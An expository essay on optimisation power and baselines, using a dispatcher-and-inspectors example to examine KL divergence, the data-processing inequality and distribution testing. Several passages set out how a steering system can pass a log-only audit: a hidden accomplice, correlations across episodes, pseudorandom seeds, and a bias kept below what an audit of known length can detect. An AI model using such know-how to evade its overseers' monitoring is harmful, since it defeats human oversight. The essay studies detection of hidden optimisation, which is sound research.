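# Can behaviour that exactly matches a baseline still be optimising?

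## The question and the ideas it needs

An optimiser, in the broad sense common among people who study agency, is a system that makes some outcomes more likely than they would have been without it. A thermostat makes some room temperatures more likely, and a chess program makes some game results more likely. This comparison requires a baseline, which is a probability distribution for how the system would behave if nothing were steering. It seems obvious, then, that a system whose behaviour exactly follows the baseline distribution is optimising nothing.

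If the claim holds, it is useful because an observer can rule out steering just by watching what a system does, without examining its internals or guessing its goals. The essay *Defining optimization* looks for "effective methods" for this sort of diagnosis. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) include detecting goals that might otherwise go unnoticed among the key aims of AI alignment research.

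A related claim in machine learning is that staying close to a trusted reference provides some safety. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and Hutter (2021) consider a program that learns to imitate a demonstrator in a world that never resets, and that asks the demonstrator for more data when it is unsure. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability stays below a bound when the imitator acts instead. The claim about optimising concerns the limiting case, where behaviour is identical to the reference, and its conclusion is much stronger.

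The claim is about a system's effects, not what it wants. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse in a maze where every turn leads into the same black hole. The mouse may want to reach the black hole, but wandering at random would get it there as well as any plan could, so a record of its steps wouldn't reveal the desire. This is consistent with the claim, because the mouse doesn't change the outcome. The claim concerns optimisation power, meaning how far a system moves outcomes towards a target relative to the baseline. There are several competing measures of this, from the one Yudkowsky (2008) proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* to the later candidates in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*.

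### A dispatcher with two roads

In a simple example, a depot has two roads into town, north and south, equally long and equally busy. Twenty vans leave each day, and a dispatcher picks a road for each one, apparently by tossing a fair coin. The observer is an auditor who has only the dispatcher's log. One day is an episode, a single run of the system from start to finish. The trajectory is everything the observer records of the behaviour in that episode, in order, here a string of twenty letters, each N or S. The baseline is the distribution that actually tossing a fair coin would give, in which each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings has the same probability.

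For each van, inspectors flip their own coin to choose which of the two roads to stand on. The number of vans they stop is the outcome, meaning the later state of the world that an optimiser might care about. The inspectors' location is a hidden variable because it affects the outcome but is not recorded in the log. If the dispatcher is honest, the inspectors stop ten vans a day on average.

### Measuring a difference

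The standard yardstick for the gap between two distributions P and Q is the KL divergence, after Kullback and Leibler. For each possible result, take the logarithm of its probability under P divided by its probability under Q, then average those logarithms using P's probabilities:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a)/Q(a)]

The divergence is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) prove in their textbook *Information Theory* that it is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It therefore suits the claim, because behaviour exactly matches the baseline if and only if its divergence from the baseline is zero.

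For a single van, a dispatcher who goes north three times out of four diverges from the fair coin by 0.75 log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits. A dispatcher who always goes north diverges by 1 bit. In the other direction, the divergence of the fair coin from always-north is infinite. Polyanskiy and Wu explain this asymmetry with the same pair of coins. Seven heads in a row make the always-heads coin more believable but can't prove it, while a single tail rules it out.

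Two variables are independent when learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. The probability of any pair of values is then the product of their separate probabilities. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution and that product. It measures how many bits of information one variable provides about the other, and it is zero only when they are independent. If the dispatcher really tosses a coin, the mutual information between the road and the inspectors' position is zero. If a friend among the inspectors phones ahead every time and the dispatcher takes the other road, it is 1 bit per van. If the friend is right three times in four, it is about 0.19 bits. This is the same as the figure for the biased coin because, once you know where the inspectors are, the odds on which road the van takes are three to one instead of even.

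### Four ways to match

"Matches the baseline" can mean at least four things, each more demanding than the one before.

1. *One path looks typical.* A single trajectory has about the probability that a random draw from the baseline would have.
2. *Single-episode match.* Each episode, taken alone, has exactly the baseline distribution.
3. *Many-episode match.* All the episodes together have the joint distribution of independent baseline episodes.
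4. *Full match.* The trajectories, together with everything else the outcome depends on, have the baseline's joint distribution.

Typicality is a weaker condition than its name suggests. For a long run of independent draws, Polyanskiy and Wu define the typical set as the sequences whose surprise per draw (the logarithm of one over the probability, divided by the length) is within a small margin of the average. As the run gets longer, nearly all the probability falls in that set. Suppose the dispatcher's coin came up north nine times in ten. A typical day would then have about eighteen norths out of twenty. Twenty norths would be the most likely single string but not a typical one, because its surprise is 0.15 bits per van and the average is 0.47. With a fair coin, every string has the same probability, so every string is typical, including twenty norths in a row.

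But surely twenty norths in a row would alarm the auditor? It would, and Altair (2023), in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, works through the reason using a coin that lands heads twenty times. The string is no less probable than any other. What condemns the fair coin is a rival hypothesis, a coin that always lands heads, which predicts the string with certainty. If the auditor had thought an always-north dispatcher a one-in-a-thousand possibility, a single such day would turn that into odds of about a thousand to one in favour. A messy string has no comparable rival. One can invent a dispatcher who always produces precisely that mess, but nobody had any reason to expect such a person beforehand. (*Defining optimization* meets the same puzzle from the other side: one can call any path whatever optimal for reaching the place where it happened to end.)

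A subtler dispatcher could choose roads from the binary digits of pi, north for 1 and south for 0, starting again from the first digit every morning. That gives eleven norths and nine souths, and one day's log looks ordinary to a casual reader. Altair also uses pi as an example. Once somebody recognises the pattern, a coin becomes a very implausible explanation. Although the path looks typical, the single-episode match fails about as badly as it can, because all the probability is on one string, 20 bits away from the baseline.

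Suppose a dispatcher tosses coins honestly every Monday and copies Monday's list from Tuesday to Friday. Each day's list, taken alone, has the same distribution as honest coin tosses, so an auditor who checks only one day's log from each week can't detect the copying. But anyone who sees Monday's list knows where every van will go until the weekend. An identity in Polyanskiy and Wu shows that the divergence of several episodes from independent baseline episodes equals the sum of each episode's own divergence plus the total correlation, which is the divergence of the joint distribution from the product of the episodes' separate distributions. For this dispatcher, each day's own divergence is zero, so all the divergence comes from the total correlation, which is 80 bits a week.

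Checking for a match over many episodes would expose the copier but not the dispatcher with the friend. The inspectors choose by fair coin, so a dispatcher who always takes the other road also produces fair-coin strings, independent from van to van and from day to day. No log of any length departs from the baseline, and the inspectors stop nobody. The steering shows up only in the 20 bits a day of mutual information between the log and the inspectors' choices, so an auditor who sees only the road letters cannot measure it. Rajcic and Søgaard warn, about goals in general, that failing to measure something within one model may only mean that the model is too limited to express it.

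A full match does exclude the friend. The claim then follows almost immediately, because the same process acts on inputs with the same distribution. The short proof uses the fact that such processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. *Bridging the Data Processing Inequality and Function-Space Variational Inference* (ICLR Blogposts) gives an accessible explanation of this fact. However, the auditor cannot check a full match from the log.

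### Equal, or merely not told apart

The discussion so far assumes that the distributions are known, but real auditors have only samples, which can never establish exact equality. *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2024) shows that what samples can establish always depends on a distance. With high probability, a good test accepts a source that fits the model and rejects one that is more than a chosen distance ε from it. There is no guarantee for a source that differs from the model by less than ε. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. When an auditor has a single sample, the false alarm rate plus the miss rate is at least 1 minus the total variation distance, and the best test achieves this minimum.

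Suppose the dispatcher leans very slightly north, 51 vans in every 100. On one van the distance from a fair coin is 0.01, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.99, which is barely better than guessing. Evidence accumulates, though. Polyanskiy and Wu show that for two fixed, different distributions the best test's error falls exponentially with the number of independent samples. After 10,000 vans, or 500 days, the leaning dispatcher averages 5,100 norths where an honest one averages 5,000, with a random scatter of about 50, and an auditor who draws the line at 5,050 gets it wrong about one time in six. (A dispatcher who knows how long the audit will last can still hide, by keeping the lean well below one over the square root of the number of vans.)

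That case was easier because the auditor knew what kind of cheating to look for. If the daily strings might depart from the baseline in any way, even the best test needs on the order of √k/ε² days, where k is the number of possible strings. With k about a million and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 100,000 days, or 280 years. Learning the whole distribution takes on the order of k/ε² days, by the bound Canonne gives, which is around a hundred million. These figures also assume that the samples are independent, an assumption the Monday copier violates.

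Differences can also stay hidden because finding them takes too much computation. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. In *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, Goldreich (1990) traces this idea to work by Goldwasser and Micali and by Yao in 1982. Statistically close distributions are always computationally indistinguishable, but so are some distributions that are statistically very far apart.

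Imagine a dispatcher with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string which no efficient algorithm can tell from coin tosses. Stretch a 128-bit seed over a year's 7,300 vans, and at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2⁷³⁰⁰ conceivable yearly logs can ever occur. The divergence from the baseline is at least 7,172 bits, and no feasible calculation on the log would turn up any of it, while a confederate who holds the seed can predict every van. (Nobody has proved that such generators exist. Goldreich shows that they exist exactly when there are two distributions that one can sample efficiently, that lie far apart, and that no efficient algorithm can distinguish.)

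The claim requires behaviour to match the baseline exactly, which can't be established by a clean audit or even by finding no difference with any feasible test. Even if the match is exact, three kinds of counterexample challenge the claim. A system might choose, for its own purposes, among paths that are all equally typical of the baseline. It might leave nearly everything to chance and choose only at a few rare moments when the choice has large effects. Or it might match the baseline exactly in every episode but steer through correlations that appear only across many episodes.

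## How optimisation power is measured, and against what baseline

A system that matches its baseline has zero optimisation power only on a scale that sets its zero at the baseline, and the scale that started the debate does not. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a reference page by a research group that studies agents, says the terminology has not settled and lists bits, robustness and several other measures of strength. Three of the four measures below give numbers for the dispatcher and the twenty vans. The fourth depends on what a system would do in conditions it may never meet.

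### How rarely would the baseline do as well?

Yudkowsky's measure, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, needs a baseline P and a preference ordering, which is a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. Take the outcome x that the system reached, add up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes ranked at least as high, and take minus the logarithm:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(outcome at least as good as x)

Each extra bit halves the share of the baseline that does at least as well. If fewer stops are better, a day on which the inspectors stop nobody scores 20 bits, because honest coin-tossing would produce such a day once in 2²⁰ days. A day with five stops scores 5.6 bits. But a day with ten stops, the number expected from honest tossing, still scores 0.77 bits, because honest tossing does that well or better on 59% of days.

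The score is never negative, and it is zero only for the worst outcome. So a system that matches its baseline gets a positive score on average. If outcomes vary continuously, without ties, the average is the same for every baseline. To score more than t bits, a result must fall in the best 2⁻ᵗ of the baseline, and a draw from the baseline does that with probability 2⁻ᵗ. The average of a quantity that is never negative is the integral, over t, of the probability that it exceeds t:

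E[OP] = ∫₀^∞ 2⁻ᵗ dt = 1/ln 2 = log₂ e ≈ 1.44 bits

Ties bring the average down. The honest dispatcher averages 1.18 bits a day, and a single coin toss averages half a bit.

This number is also used in statistics. A P-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed if a model is true. Greenland and Rafi (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, measure the information against a model as minus the logarithm of the P-value. A true model yields 1.44 bits on average, which they call "noise". The statistician I. J. Good subtracted this average from the measure, but Greenland and Rafi don't, because the subtraction gives negative values to unsurprising data.

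For optimisation, negative scores seem right. Altair says in a footnote to *Draft: Introduction to optimization* that the average state feels as if it should score zero and the worst state less than zero. He puts the "default" at one bit, which is the median score of a random draw; the mean is 1.44. The correction also matters more as days go by. Without it, the honest dispatcher accumulates about 294 bits over 250 working days while steering nothing.

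Altair's later *Draft: The optimization toolbox* contains a version that corrects for this by measuring how far a trajectory climbs the ranking, then subtracting the average climb of the system's default behaviour. A system that matches the default scores zero on average.

Even with the subtraction, a single result's score doesn't show whether an optimiser is present. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined knowing in advance that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence *against* an optimiser, even though the baseline does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

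### Divergence and expected utility

The KL divergence D(Q‖P) of the system's distribution Q from the baseline P is zero for an exact match, without correction. It doesn't use a ranking of outcomes either, which is a weakness in a measure of optimisation. If the dispatcher's friend reports every van to the inspectors, so that they stop all twenty, the divergence for the number of stops is 20 bits, the same as if they had stopped none.

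MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, describe a repair that they credit to Scott Garrabrant. It uses a utility function u, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. The optimisation in Q is then the least divergence that would have achieved an average at least as good:

OP(Q) = min D(R‖P), over all distributions R with E_R[u] ≥ E_Q[u]

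Suppose a dispatcher arranges for exactly five stops every day. That outcome diverges from the baseline by 6.08 bits. But the cheapest way to average five stops is to give each van a one-in-four chance of being stopped, which costs only 3.77 bits, so the dispatcher gets credit for 3.77 and the rest is wasted motion. If Q equals P, the minimum is zero, because the baseline itself already does well enough. (The measure as stated ignores changes for the worse. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel add a matching term for those.)

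Multiplying each baseline probability by e^(k·u(x)) and rescaling so that the total is one gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the baseline for a given expected value of u. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, use the same construction as their example of an optimiser and call k its optimising power. Their general definition requires that k = 0 leaves the distribution unchanged, but an unchanged distribution doesn't show that k is zero. As k grows, they require only that the expected value of the target never falls and that it approaches its maximum in the limit. An optimiser that did nothing until k passed some threshold would satisfy this definition, and its k would describe a setting of the optimiser rather than its effect on the world.

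The simplest measure of effect is the gain in expected utility, E_Q[u] − E_P[u]. If utility depends only on the trajectory, an exact match makes this gain zero, because both expectations average the same utilities with the same probabilities. If utility also depends on something outside the log, the gain can be nonzero even when the log matches exactly. The table gives the figures for one day, with the inspectors still choosing their roads by tossing a fair coin.

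| Dispatcher | Divergence of the log (bits) | Average Yudkowsky score (bits) | Divergence of the number of stops (bits) | Stops avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Always sends vans north | 20 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Has a friend who is right three times in four | 0 | 6.22 | 3.77 | 5 |
| Has a friend who is always right | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The always-north dispatcher departs from the baseline as far as possible but gains nothing. The two dispatchers with a friend do gain, even though their logs match the baseline exactly. If the inspectors' positions are independent of the log, the data-processing inequality implies that the stops can't diverge from their baseline by more than the log does.

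A well-known problem with expected utility is that its units are arbitrary. A utility function is fixed only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. The constant cancels when the baseline's expected utility is subtracted, but the multiplier doesn't, so avoiding ten stops counts as 10 if one measures in stops and 1,000 if one measures in pounds of fines. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed the properties a better measure should have. It should vary continuously, ignore both the constant and the multiplier, be zero when expected utility is unchanged, rise when expected utility rises, and equal the average of scores given to single outcomes. They proved that the only measures with all these properties are expected utilities, shifted to put the baseline at zero and divided by some chosen unit, such as the difference in utility between two particular outcomes. Any other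 measure must therefore give up at least one of these properties, and Garrabrant's proposal gives up the requirement that the measure be an average of scores given to single outcomes.

They also tried to put utilities into Yudkowsky's formula. They measured every utility from the worst possible outcome and asked what fraction of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This removes the problem of units but makes the score depend on what the worst outcome is. They conclude that adding a terrible outcome that never happens could push the score as low as one likes. In the van example, however, adding such an outcome raises the score. If each stop counts as a loss of one and the worst case is twenty stops, a day without stops scores 19 bits. Adding an impossible disaster worth minus a million raises the score to 20, Yudkowsky's original figure,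 because the differences in utility between ordinary days become negligible. Their objection still holds, because an outcome that never happens shouldn't change the score.

Yudkowsky's measure ignores the size of the gain, so it can give a higher score to a system that earns less. Suppose a day's takings can be £0, £100 or £110, and the baseline gives £0 half the time and £110 only once in 1,024 days. A dispatcher who always takes £100 scores 1 bit. One who takes £110 half the time and nothing otherwise averages 5 bits, but earns only £55 a day on average. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* defended this sort of result, arguing that robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may take more optimisation than doing a menial job, even if the job pays better. The reply was that one might want to credit only *useful* optimisation. This disagreement over whether "optimisation" refers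 to difficulty or benefit makes no difference to a system whose outcomes have exactly the baseline distribution, because it has achieved nothing difficult or beneficial relative to that baseline.

### What the system would do if disturbed

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of targets, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If somebody overwrites the estimate while the program runs, it will still arrive at 1.41421. Billiard balls aren't an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where the balls come to rest. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser either, although it confines the water to a tiny part of the space it could otherwise occupy,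 because a molecule placed outside the bottle shows no tendency to go back.

Flint also describes a ball in a valley, with a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If nothing blocks the slope, gravity brings the ball down and the robot can stand idle, so the ball's path is exactly what it would have been without the robot. If a barrier blocks the slope, gravity alone leaves the ball stuck, but the robot lifts it over. Flint concludes that the valley with the robot is the stronger optimising system. By Flint's measure, then, a system can match its baseline exactly whenever the slope is clear and still optimise more than the baseline does.

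The idle robot has a capacity to optimise, but optimisation power is a shift in outcomes relative to the baseline. A fire engine that stays in its station all year has put out no fires, however good it is at putting them out. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* also separates capacity from outcomes. Altair starts from a case where a system has already done a lot of optimising, then separately asks how much of the starting state one could change before the result disappeared.

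This reply works for an exact match, but not for a record that only looks like one. Suppose a barrier has a 1% chance of appearing in each episode. The ball then reaches the bottom 99% of the time without the robot and every time with it. The outcome distributions differ by about 0.0145 bits, so they don't match exactly. But an observer who watches a hundred episodes has a 37% chance of seeing no barrier, and would then be unable to tell the two valleys apart. The match is exact only if barriers have probability zero, and in that case the robot never changes anything.

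None of this would reassure somebody who plans to move the robot to a valley full of barriers, because its optimisation was measured as zero in the old valley, against a different baseline.

### Which baseline?

The ball at the bottom scores many bits against a baseline in which it could be anywhere, but none against a baseline that includes the slope and gravity. Altair makes the same point in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* with an imaginary planet covered in cloud. Space probes land all over it and then roll towards each other, which is surprising until somebody learns that the surface has craters.

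He also considers a rocket bringing samples home from that planet. The baseline could assign equal probability to every position in a volume of space that contains both planets, to every outcome that releases the same energy as the fuel, or to every orbit with that energy that passes through the launch site. The rocket's arrival becomes less surprising as one assumes more about the rocket.

Taken far enough, this puts the optimiser inside the baseline. Suppose the auditor knows nothing about coins and estimates the baseline from last year's logs, when the same dispatcher was already sending every van north. This year's logs match that baseline exactly, so the divergence is zero. If the friend was always right last year too, the inspectors stopped nobody then either, so the baseline probability of doing that well is 1, and Yudkowsky's score and the gain in utility are both zero. Since all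 three measures fail together, a better formula won't help, and the auditor has to get the baseline from a source that the dispatcher didn't influence.

Yudkowsky notices a milder form of this in how people judge intelligence. They give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even ones a chimpanzee would find very hard, because their baseline already includes their own minds. A reader took this further in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, arguing that since a program can now play provably correct checkers from the opening position, playing checkers perfectly would require no optimisation power, any more than water needs it to run downhill. Others objected that having a solution doesn't mean no optimisation went into producing it. Both sides have a point, because the reader's baseline includes the program, while the objectors use one where nobody has written it.

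"If nothing were steering" could also mean either that a coin makes the dispatcher's choices or that nobody makes them and the vans stay in the depot. A dispatcher who honestly tosses a coin diverges infinitely from the empty-depot baseline, because that baseline gives probability zero to every log with a van in it. The coin is the right baseline for an auditor who wants to know whether the choice of road helps vans get past the inspectors, and the empty depot is right for an owner wondering whether to employ a dispatcher at all. Anyone who claims that a system matches the baseline therefore needs to specify what would replace the system.

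### Targets chosen after the event

Yudkowsky's measure takes the ranking of outcomes as given. In *Draft: Detecting optimization*, Altair worries that if it isn't given, someone could look at where a system ended up, rank that state highest, and call the system a strong optimiser. For example, if we rank any string of roads from the honest dispatcher above all the others, the baseline probability of doing as well is 2⁻²⁰, so the dispatcher scores 20 bits. The dispatcher can score 20 bits again the next day with a new ranking. If states vary continuously, the score is infinite.

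This problem doesn't defeat the claim, because it doesn't affect every measure. It arises when a measure scores a single result against a target chosen to fit that result. The divergence uses no ranking. The gain in expected utility does use one, but it compares averages over whole distributions, so when the distributions are equal, the gain is zero for any fixed utility function.

Altair's remedy is to penalise elaborate targets. Altair treats each computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from, and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. The length of the shortest program that produces a string is its Kolmogorov complexity. A typical string of coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself, so specifying the target takes about as many bits as the 20 the dispatcher seems to score, and the net score is around zero. A year of nothing but norths takes 7,300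 bits to write out but only a line of code to generate, so its net score is high.

A counting argument shows how well this protects an honest dispatcher. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one in 2ᶜ of the strings of length n can be shortened by more than c bits. An honest dispatcher's log can therefore be shortened by more than ten bits on fewer than one day in 1,024, however hard the auditor looks for patterns. *Measuring Optimization Power* has a related test that also counts the length of the goal's description. Telling somebody what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total message, which includes that description and the observations.

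This remedy has limits. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and its value depends somewhat on the programming language. Something can also have a short description without being the work of an optimiser. Yudkowsky points out that if a coin always comes up heads, we can say just that, without adding that the coin wants to come up heads. The remedy also assumes that real targets are simple. Altair thinks they are because an optimiser that represents its target internally is only part of the world it is optimising, so the representation has to be much smaller than a description of the whole world. Dingle and Hutter (2026) give some independent support in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, arguing that under certain circumstances the best and worst solutions to a problem are more likely to have low complexity.

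A complicated target is legitimate if someone fixed it beforehand. Suppose the dispatcher's accomplice seals a random-looking list of twenty roads in an envelope on Monday night, and the vans follow it exactly on Tuesday. The match counts as 20 bits of optimisation, with nothing subtracted for the length of the target's description, because the list was written before the vans set out.

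## The proof that matched trajectories carry no optimisation power

When a system's outcomes have exactly the baseline distribution, the divergence and the gain in expected utility are both zero. But the auditor has only a log, so the proof must also show that matching logs imply matching outcomes. The data-processing inequality shows this, because putting two distributions through the same process never increases the KL divergence between them.

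The result predates its use in discussions of optimisers. Cover and Thomas (2006), in *Elements of Information Theory*, prove it as a version of the second law of thermodynamics. They illustrate it by imagining that Canada and England redistribute wealth through the same tax system. The divergence between the two countries' distributions of wealth never grows, however different they are at first. In *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?*, Cover traces versions of the theorem back to a 1959 book by Kullback.

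The theorem implies that the divergence in any distant outcome can be no larger than the divergence in what the optimiser directly did.

### The derivation

The proof models the world as a series of layers, starting with the trajectory, M₀. M₁ is the state of the world a little later, M₂ the state after that, and so on until the outcome. Each layer depends only on the previous one and chance, so the series is a Markov chain. In the van example, M₀ is the day's list of roads and a later layer is the number of vans stopped. The inspectors' coin tosses are part of the chance between those two layers.

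Let P be the baseline distribution over all the layers and Q the distribution with the system in place. The two may differ in M₀, but the rest of the world works the same way in both. If x is the state of one layer and y the state of the next, this means that

Q(y|x) = P(y|x)

The proof consists of writing the divergence of the pair (x, y) in two ways. The probability of a pair is the probability of x times the probability of y given x, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence splits into two parts:

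D(Q(x,y)‖P(x,y)) = D(Q(x)‖P(x)) + D(Q(y|x)‖P(y|x))

This is the chain rule. The last term is the divergence between the two conditional distributions of y given x, averaged over x drawn from Q. Here those conditional distributions are the same, so the term is zero and the divergence between the joint distributions is D(Q(x)‖P(x)).

But one can also split the pair in the other order, starting with y:

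D(Q(x,y)‖P(x,y)) = D(Q(y)‖P(y)) + D(Q(x|y)‖P(x|y))

Both right-hand sides equal the same quantity, so

D(Q(x)‖P(x)) = D(Q(y)‖P(y)) + D(Q(x|y)‖P(x|y))

The last term is again an average of divergences, and divergences are never negative. Dropping it leaves the theorem:

D(Q(y)‖P(y)) ≤ D(Q(x)‖P(x))

The same argument works for the next pair of layers, and the next, all the way to the outcome.

The proof does not require the states to be countable. *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025) contains the same proof for general spaces, including continuous ones, provided that anything with probability zero under the baseline also has probability zero under the system. If the system violates this condition, its divergence is infinite at the start, so the inequality still holds but is uninformative.

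### A marble in a box

A marble in a box is equally likely to be in any of sixteen slots, arranged in a four-by-four grid. Somebody turns the box on its side, shakes it and sets it down, so that the marble ends up in one of the four slots along the lower edge, each equally likely. Going from sixteen possibilities to four takes two halvings, or two bits. The divergence formula gives the same result, because the probability of each of those four slots has risen fourfold, from 1/16 to 1/4, and log₂ 4 = 2.

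Now suppose a passer-by knocks the box. Half the time the marble stays put, and half the time it jumps to a slot chosen at random from all sixteen. If nobody had tipped the box, the knock would make no difference to the distribution, which would remain 1/16 everywhere. If somebody had, each lower slot now has probability 5/32 and each of the other twelve has 1/32. The divergence is

(5/8) log₂ 2.5 + (3/8) log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.45 bits

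so the knock has destroyed about 1.55 of the two bits.

Those 1.55 bits are exactly the term the proof drops. The term measures how much two people who see the marble after the knock would disagree, on average, about where it was before, if one knows about the tipping and the other assumes the baseline. When the marble turns up in an upper slot, the first person is certain that it came from the lower edge, while the second thinks it was probably in the same upper slot all along, so their beliefs diverge by 3 bits. When it turns up in a lower slot, they nearly agree, with a divergence of 0.68 bits. The marble turns up in an upper slot three times in eight and in a lower slot five times in eight, which gives an average of 1.55 bits.

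A second knock of the same kind leaves 0.12 bits. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys ways to bound how much divergence can survive a noisy stage. One that is easy to apply here uses the two starting points whose results differ most. The fraction of the divergence that survives is at most the total variation distance between those two results. For the knock, that distance is one half, because half the time the marble goes to a random slot wherever it began. So ten knocks leave at most 2/1,024 of a bit, and in fact much less.

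Some noise does no damage. If the knock only moves the marble sideways within its row, a marble on the lower edge stays on the lower edge and both bits survive. Polyanskiy and Wu give a criterion from Ahlswede and Gács for telling this kind of noise from the damaging kind when there are finitely many states. It uses a network in which a line joins each starting slot to every slot where the marble could end up. If the whole network is connected, the stage always destroys at least some fixed fraction of the divergence. With sideways knocks, the rows aren't connected to each other, so there is no such guarantee.

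### What follows for an exact match

The theorem is a bound on bits, and the claim about exact matches is a corollary of it. If the divergence at the trajectory is zero, it must also be zero at every later layer. Every outcome y therefore has the same probability with the system as without it, and for any utility function u that depends on the outcome,

Σ Q(y) u(y) = Σ P(y) u(y)

The auditor doesn't have to know what the dispatcher wants, or when. If the premises hold, an honest-looking distribution of logs rules out steering towards fewer stops tonight and towards anything else next year. (The reverse inference fails, as the always-north dispatcher shows.)

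The corollary can be proved without using divergence. The probability of an outcome is the sum, over trajectories, of the probability of the trajectory times the probability that the world turns it into that outcome. If neither of those probabilities changes, the sum doesn't change. So for an exact match, the proof amounts to the remark that the same inputs to the same machine give the same distribution of outputs. The inequality is useful when the match is slightly off, because it limits how many bits can reach the outcome. Since the exact case is nearly a tautology, anyone who disputes the claim has to dispute its premises.

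### The premises

Let a be the recorded trajectory, h everything else that affects the outcome, and y the outcome. The probability of all three together is a product:

Q(a, h, y) = Q(a) · Q(h|a) · Q(y|a, h)

The outcome is sure to match the baseline if each of these factors does. That takes four premises.

1. The rest of the world responds to a given trajectory in the same way, whoever or whatever produced it. This fixes the last factor. Suppose the inspectors hear that a known smuggler has taken over the depot, and call in enough colleagues to watch both roads. The new dispatcher may toss the coin as honestly as the old one, but the same list of roads now leads to more stops.

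2. The system reaches the outcome only through the recorded trajectory. A dispatcher who tosses the coin honestly but tells the drivers to set off at five in the morning, before the inspectors are up, has a perfect log and no stops.

3. Nothing else that affects the outcome is correlated with the system's choices, beyond whatever correlation the baseline already has. Together with the second premise this fixes the middle factor. The friend among the inspectors breaks it, which opens the way to choosing among equally typical paths.

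4. The distributions are equal exactly, and over everything that counts. A near miss leaves room for rare choices with large effects. If the outcome depends on a whole week of logs, then the week's joint distribution has to match, which the Monday copier's does not.

The second and third premises are demanding because they concern things the auditor hasn't recorded. The auditor can weaken them by recording more. If the log also included departure times and the inspectors' positions, these would become part of M₀ and the theorem would apply to the longer record. With the friend who is right three times in four, the letters and positions together diverge by 3.77 bits a day. The number of stops diverges by the same amount, so none of the divergence is lost between the two. But to guard against every side channel, the auditor would need to record everything that affects the outcome, and could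 then just as well look at the outcome directly.

### Objections to the theorem

Some doubts concern the baseline. Suppose an online game accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second, and a player has an hour to make something absurd happen, such as every character falling over dead at once. The player's inputs can diverge from random key-pressing by at most 36 million bits, so the player can't make the event certain unless random key-pressing would cause it with a probability of at least 2⁻³⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. But it isn't clear why random key-pressing should be the baseline. If the baseline is instead an absent player, who presses no keys, a single key press has infinite divergence and the bound disappears. With random key-pressing as the baseline, the bound hardly needs a theorem, because if some sequence of inputs causes the event, random pressing causes it with at least the probability of producing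 that sequence.

This is a fair complaint about how much the bound tells anyone in practice, but the proof still holds because it works for any baseline. The choice of baseline has to be justified separately, much as the starting probabilities in statistical mechanics do. A more informative baseline might be a player who acts from habit, simulated by a model that predicts each key press from the last few. The corollary is true for any of these baselines, but what it implies depends on which one is used. If the baseline is the absent player, matching it exactly means pressing nothing for an hour, and few people would dispute that someone who does that has not steered the game.

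A more striking objection involves someone who sends a few lines of code to a remote server, starting a superintelligent system that rearranges the world. If the message is fifty characters long, with 64 possible characters in each place, it carries at most 300 bits relative to random typing. Yet the resulting optimisation of the world seems to be more than 300 bits.

It can, because the divergence at the far end compares the world after this message with the world after a random one. A random typist would produce the same fifty characters with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰, and the server would then do the same things. Any optimising that the new system does itself belongs to the machinery that the two distributions share, so under the theorem the sender contributes only the act of starting it. Starting the system doesn't let the sender choose its goal, and the message needs another ten bits to select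 one goal from 1,024 equally likely ones.

I don't think this is a refutation, but it does show that the number of bits is a poor guide to importance, because three hundred bits could be enough to remake a planet.

The corollary still holds, because a system that sends those lines exactly as often as the baseline would does not make what follows any more likely.

When a later stage is itself an optimiser, the first system's effect can seem to grow. Tidying a file, for example, might help a compression program shrink it further. Whether the effect does grow depends on whether it is measured by the drop in entropy, which is the average surprise of a distribution, or by the KL divergence between the distributions with and without the system. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 128 slots, and a system confines it to the first 64. Entropy is 7 bits without the system and 6 with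 it, so both measures give 1 bit. A sorting machine then empties the first 64 slots into cups, four slots to a cup, and the other 64 two slots to a cup. Entropy is now 5.5 bits without the system and 4 with it, so the gap has widened to 1.5 bits, but the KL divergence is still 1 bit.

The theorem holds for divergence but not for differences in entropy. The second law of thermodynamics has the same complication. Cover and Thomas point out that entropy can fall along a Markov chain, even though the divergence between two distributions on that chain never rises. Entropy is guaranteed not to fall only if the chain's steady state gives every state equal probability. Merhav (2010), in *Data Processing Theorems and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, derives both the second law and a family of data-processing theorems from a single, more general principle about Markov processes.

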